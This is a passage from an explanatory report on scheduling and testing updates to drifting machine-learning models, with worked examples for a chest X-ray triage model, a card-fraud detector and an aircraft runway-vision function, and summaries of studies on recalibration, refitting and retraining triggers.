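Any of these schedules is much better than leaving the model unchanged for two years, but the choice between them is less obvious. Quarterly updates catch about seven more cases a year than yearly updates. However, a single bad update that lowers performance by five points would cancel more than a year of that benefit, because it would cause about 13 misses before anyone could detect it, or 17 with the label delay.

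That figure applies only if later versions also have the fault, which is likely if the maker trains each version starting from the previous one's parameters. If the next quarterly release happened to remove the fault, the bad version would cause only about six extra misses.

Whether quarterly updating is worthwhile depends on how many bad versions reach patients. It adds three updates a year, and a bad one causes 17 misses, so the benefit disappears if about 14% of updates, or one in seven, are that bad. Suppose one in five of the maker's candidates is five points worse than the old version. Without a test, the three extra updates would cause about ten misses a year on average, more than the seven they save. With a test that passes only 5% of such candidates, they would cause about half a miss. (Testing has a cost too, since the old version stays in use for another quarter whenever a candidate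 fails.)

The break-even point moves with the speed of drift:

| Fall in sensitivity each quarter | Cases saved by quarterly instead of yearly updates | Share of bad updates that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 1.8 a year | 4% |
| 1 point | 7.2 a year | 14% |
| 3 points | 21.6 a year | 42% |

Larger networks also gain more from frequent updates. With ten times as many patients, quarterly updating would save 72 cases a year. A bad update would cause about 53 misses: 13 before there were enough cases to detect it, as in the smaller network, and 40 during the wait for labels. About 45% of updates would have to be bad to cancel the saving, a much larger share than in the smaller network.

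If performance drops suddenly, for example because of a new scanner, the update schedule matters much less, because the maker can prepare an update as soon as it has enough labelled images from that scanner.

### A longer test makes the new version older

The assumption that every update restores sensitivity to 90% is too optimistic. To release a version in December, the maker has to test it on images with known diagnoses, the newest of which date from October. If the test requires 224 positive cases, its images go back to the spring, and the training images are older than that. When the version goes into use, its training data are at least seven and a half months old and its sensitivity has already fallen by about 2.5 percentage points.

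The table below includes this ageing. The twice-yearly and yearly schedules use the most cautious tests from the earlier table, while the quarterly schedule uses the smallest test, without correction.

| Schedule | Positive cases in each test | Age of newest training data at release | Extra missed cases a year | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 99 | 4.5 months | 10 | 87.5% |
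| Twice a year | 224 | 7.6 months | 17 | 85.5% |
| Yearly | 172 | 6.3 months | 20 | 83.9% |

Yearly updates are too infrequent for this rate of drift, because sensitivity falls below 85% before each release. The yearly limit in the example FDA plan would suit only a model whose sensitivity falls more slowly.

Quarterly updates have the fewest expected misses but give the network less protection against approving a worse model. If all four candidates in a year were five points worse, the chance of approving at least one would be 19%, compared with 5% under the twice-yearly schedule. A maker with no record of successful updates should probably start with two a year and consider quarterly releases once several versions have done well in use.

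If even two updates a year were too slow, the maker could add hospitals to supply more labels or remove the fastest-changing images from the operating domain. It could also make smaller changes, which need less data.

### When a small correction is enough

Most studies of updating strategies use clinical models that predict a patient's risk. The smallest update adjusts only the intercept of the calibration line, and a slightly larger one also adjusts the slope. Refitting re-estimates every coefficient, and full retraining or redevelopment can also change the model's design.

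Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, used a statistical test to decide when and how much to update a model, and compared this approach with never updating and with refitting every year. The test mostly led to occasional recalibration, and they found that the resulting predictions were better calibrated than those from either alternative. The best timing and size of update differed between regression models, random forests and neural networks.

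*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later study by Davis's group of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than either the original or one retrained every year.

The amount of new data may explain much of this pattern. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from US students' answers to 14 survey questions in 2015 and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four. The researchers then tried different updates on samples of 250 to 4,000 newly labelled students.

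With 250 labels, which included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 compared with no update. Adjusting the intercept gave better results than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 labels, the researchers counted how often each method met their standard for close calibration:

| Update | Repetitions that met the standard, across the four surveys |
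|---|---|
| Intercept only | 76–88% |
| Intercept and slope | 66–84% |
| Refitting | 22–70% |

An intercept is a single number, so a small sample can estimate it fairly well. Refitting estimates many numbers from the same few events, and chance can push them in the wrong direction. Building a model on more recent data, from the previous survey, did not reliably improve calibration over the 2015 score either. Ma and colleagues also cite research by Simon and colleagues on about 13.1 million later health visits, in which redeveloping a suicide-risk model every year had no consistent advantage.

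Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every updating method beat no updating, but refitting never did better than recalibration. Vergouwe (2017) examined a procedure for choosing the simplest adequate update. For a prostate cancer model, the procedure selected a change of intercept. Revising the whole model looked significantly better in a separate test, but the revised model overfitted.

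Sometimes it is best not to update a model. The 2021 survey found that the suicide-risk score was already well calibrated, and updating it on small samples only made the results more variable. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updating worsened calibration in simulations with a constant event rate. When the event rate changed, the model without updates drifted away from the correct risks, while the updating methods gave similar results to one another.

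Larger changes work better when the model needs new information. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a statistical test selected refitting over recalibration on two datasets, but refitting reduced the prediction error only slightly more than recalibration did. On one dataset, the error was 0.158 after recalibration, 0.157 after refitting, and 0.150 after adding a hormone measurement.

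Most of these models have no more than a few dozen inputs, and a wrong average risk is easy to correct with one number. For the X-ray model, the equivalent small change is a new flagging threshold.

The studies also suggest checking a model more often than changing it. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, a test applied quarterly selected no change on 12 of 24 occasions, an adjustment of the intercept or slope on seven, and refitting on five.

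### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the timing of updates as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of errors. Retraining costs include validation, which can be expensive in high-stakes uses. The researchers derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth doing:

r ≤ T − √(α / L)

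T is the number of periods in the plan. L is the largest possible difference in error rate between models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. If the right-hand side is below 1, retraining isn't worthwhile during the plan.

For one year of the X-ray model, T is four quarters and L is 0.01. With 120 positive cases a quarter, an update whose cost equals the harm from c missed cases has α = c/120. If c exceeds about 11, the limit falls below 1 and the maker should not update the model that year. The limit is loose, so updating may stop being worthwhile at a lower cost. It also depends on an estimate of L, which a sudden change could make badly wrong.

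One way to decide whether to retrain is to forecast the accuracy of current and future models. In a test of this method on electricity-price data, the best possible schedule, chosen with knowledge of the future, had no retrainings when the cost of retraining was high and an average of 5.6 when it was low. The forecasting method averaged 0.1 and 2.5. Drift detectors triggered the same number in both cases because they don't factor in that cost. The forecasting method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets.

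Drift detectors have other problems as retraining triggers. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated a simple classifier that processed 10,000 cases and could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. Conditions changed halfway through. The table shows the average accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| When the model retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switches |
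|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a drift detector raised an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Chance variation often triggered the error threshold, using up most of its retrainings before conditions had changed. The drift detector usually missed gradual change. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule when conditions kept switching back and forth, but the difference could have been due to chance.

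Models that learned from every case did better still, averaging about 77% whether or not they were also retrained. This supports learning in use where conditions allow it. But the simulation used a simple linear classifier and supplied each correct answer immediately after the prediction, not two months later as in the X-ray network. It also put every retrained model into use without testing it first, so it can't show whether frequent updating is safe.

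Dasari's results support a schedule for preparing and testing updates, but the maker shouldn't release a version just because it is due. An alarm between scheduled updates should prompt an investigation, which may lead to an early update or a scanner repair.

### A fraud detector

Suppose a card company processes 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of fraud when new, but that rate falls by one percentage point a week as criminals change their methods. Customers report most missed fraud within two weeks.

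The company sees about 36,500 frauds a year. Updating every quarter would let through about 2,370 more of them than a model that stayed at 90%, while updating every two weeks would let through only about 365 more. If one update were five points worse, the company could detect this two and a half days after labels began to arrive. The bad update would let through about 83 extra frauds before the company restored the old version. Updating every two weeks would therefore be worthwhile even if many of the updates were bad.

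The company gets enough frauds to test a new version every two weeks. With a two-point margin, a correction for 26 tests a year, and a disagreement rate of 4%, each test needs about 1,390 frauds, and the company gets 1,400 in two weeks. A program could run the test and install versions that pass, while staff monitor the results and keep the previous version ready.

The company shouldn't wait for a drift detector to trigger each update. When Dasari tried one on a set of payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, false alarms used up the whole retraining allowance in 51 of 54 trial settings. The company also has to investigate a sample of the payments it blocks, because customers can't report whether a payment that never went through was fraudulent.

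### An aircraft vision function

An aircraft might use a camera and a neural network to find the runway and guide its landing. Runways, markings and lights change slowly, so the model may stay accurate for years. Satellite positioning can show where the runway really was on almost every flight, which gives engineers plenty of labels for detecting ordinary errors.

Those labels provide little evidence about the most important failure, a high-confidence error close to the ground. If engineers replayed a million recorded landings without finding one, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on its rate at three in a million. The replay also couldn't show how the aircraft and pilots would have responded to different guidance. An airline can restore the old version overnight, but that would be too late to correct an error in the last few seconds of a landing.

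The maker should keep this model fixed and release a new version only for a specific reason, such as a newly discovered defect or a new type of runway light. That might mean years between releases. The FAA suggests using in-service data to judge how urgently a deficiency needs correcting. If engineers found that the network misread a certain type of light, airlines could stop using the function at airports with that light while the maker developed and tested a fix.

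Even when drift is slow, such a function is not easy to approve in the first place, and European guidance would not initially accept one this critical. The FAA suggests gaining early experience with small uncrewed or experimental aircraft, where a failure would usually do less harm.

### Common mistakes

Automatic retraining without a test is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the software can report success every month when all it has confirmed is that training finished. If some of a month's cases are mislabelled, the retrained model could be worse than the old one and still be deployed to every hospital the same night.

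Freezing a model without monitoring it can do more damage over time, even though its maker might have chosen a fixed model because it seemed safer. If the X-ray model kept losing one percentage point a quarter, it would miss about 96 urgent cases in its third year, twice as many as a model that stayed at 90%.

Engineers sometimes test a version, then add the test images to the training data and retrain the model before release. This uses every available label, but the hospitals receive a model that nobody has tested. The maker should release the version that passed and save the test images for training the next one.

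Updates can also be scheduled more often than they can be completed. In one of Dasari's simulations, the model was due to retrain every 500 cases, but 520 cases arrived in the time it took to train and install each version. It therefore skipped every second retraining and completed about 10 instead of 20. The X-ray maker can avoid this by collecting cases for the next test while waiting for the last diagnoses from the current one.

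Frequent updates can make a model adapt too closely to recent patients. Burgon and colleagues suggest that a model updated rarely on large, varied datasets can prioritize learning new information, while a frequently updated model needs more stability. If the X-ray maker trained each version only on the latest three months, a winter with many pneumonia patients might make the model worse at finding collapsed lungs in spring.

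Some makers have no schedule and update a model when someone complains or when they have time. Tanner (2024) recommends a planned process instead, in which the maker continually reviews performance and bases updates on data. The X-ray maker could review the model every quarter, prepare an update twice a year, and record a decision to keep the old version whenever the new one fails its test.
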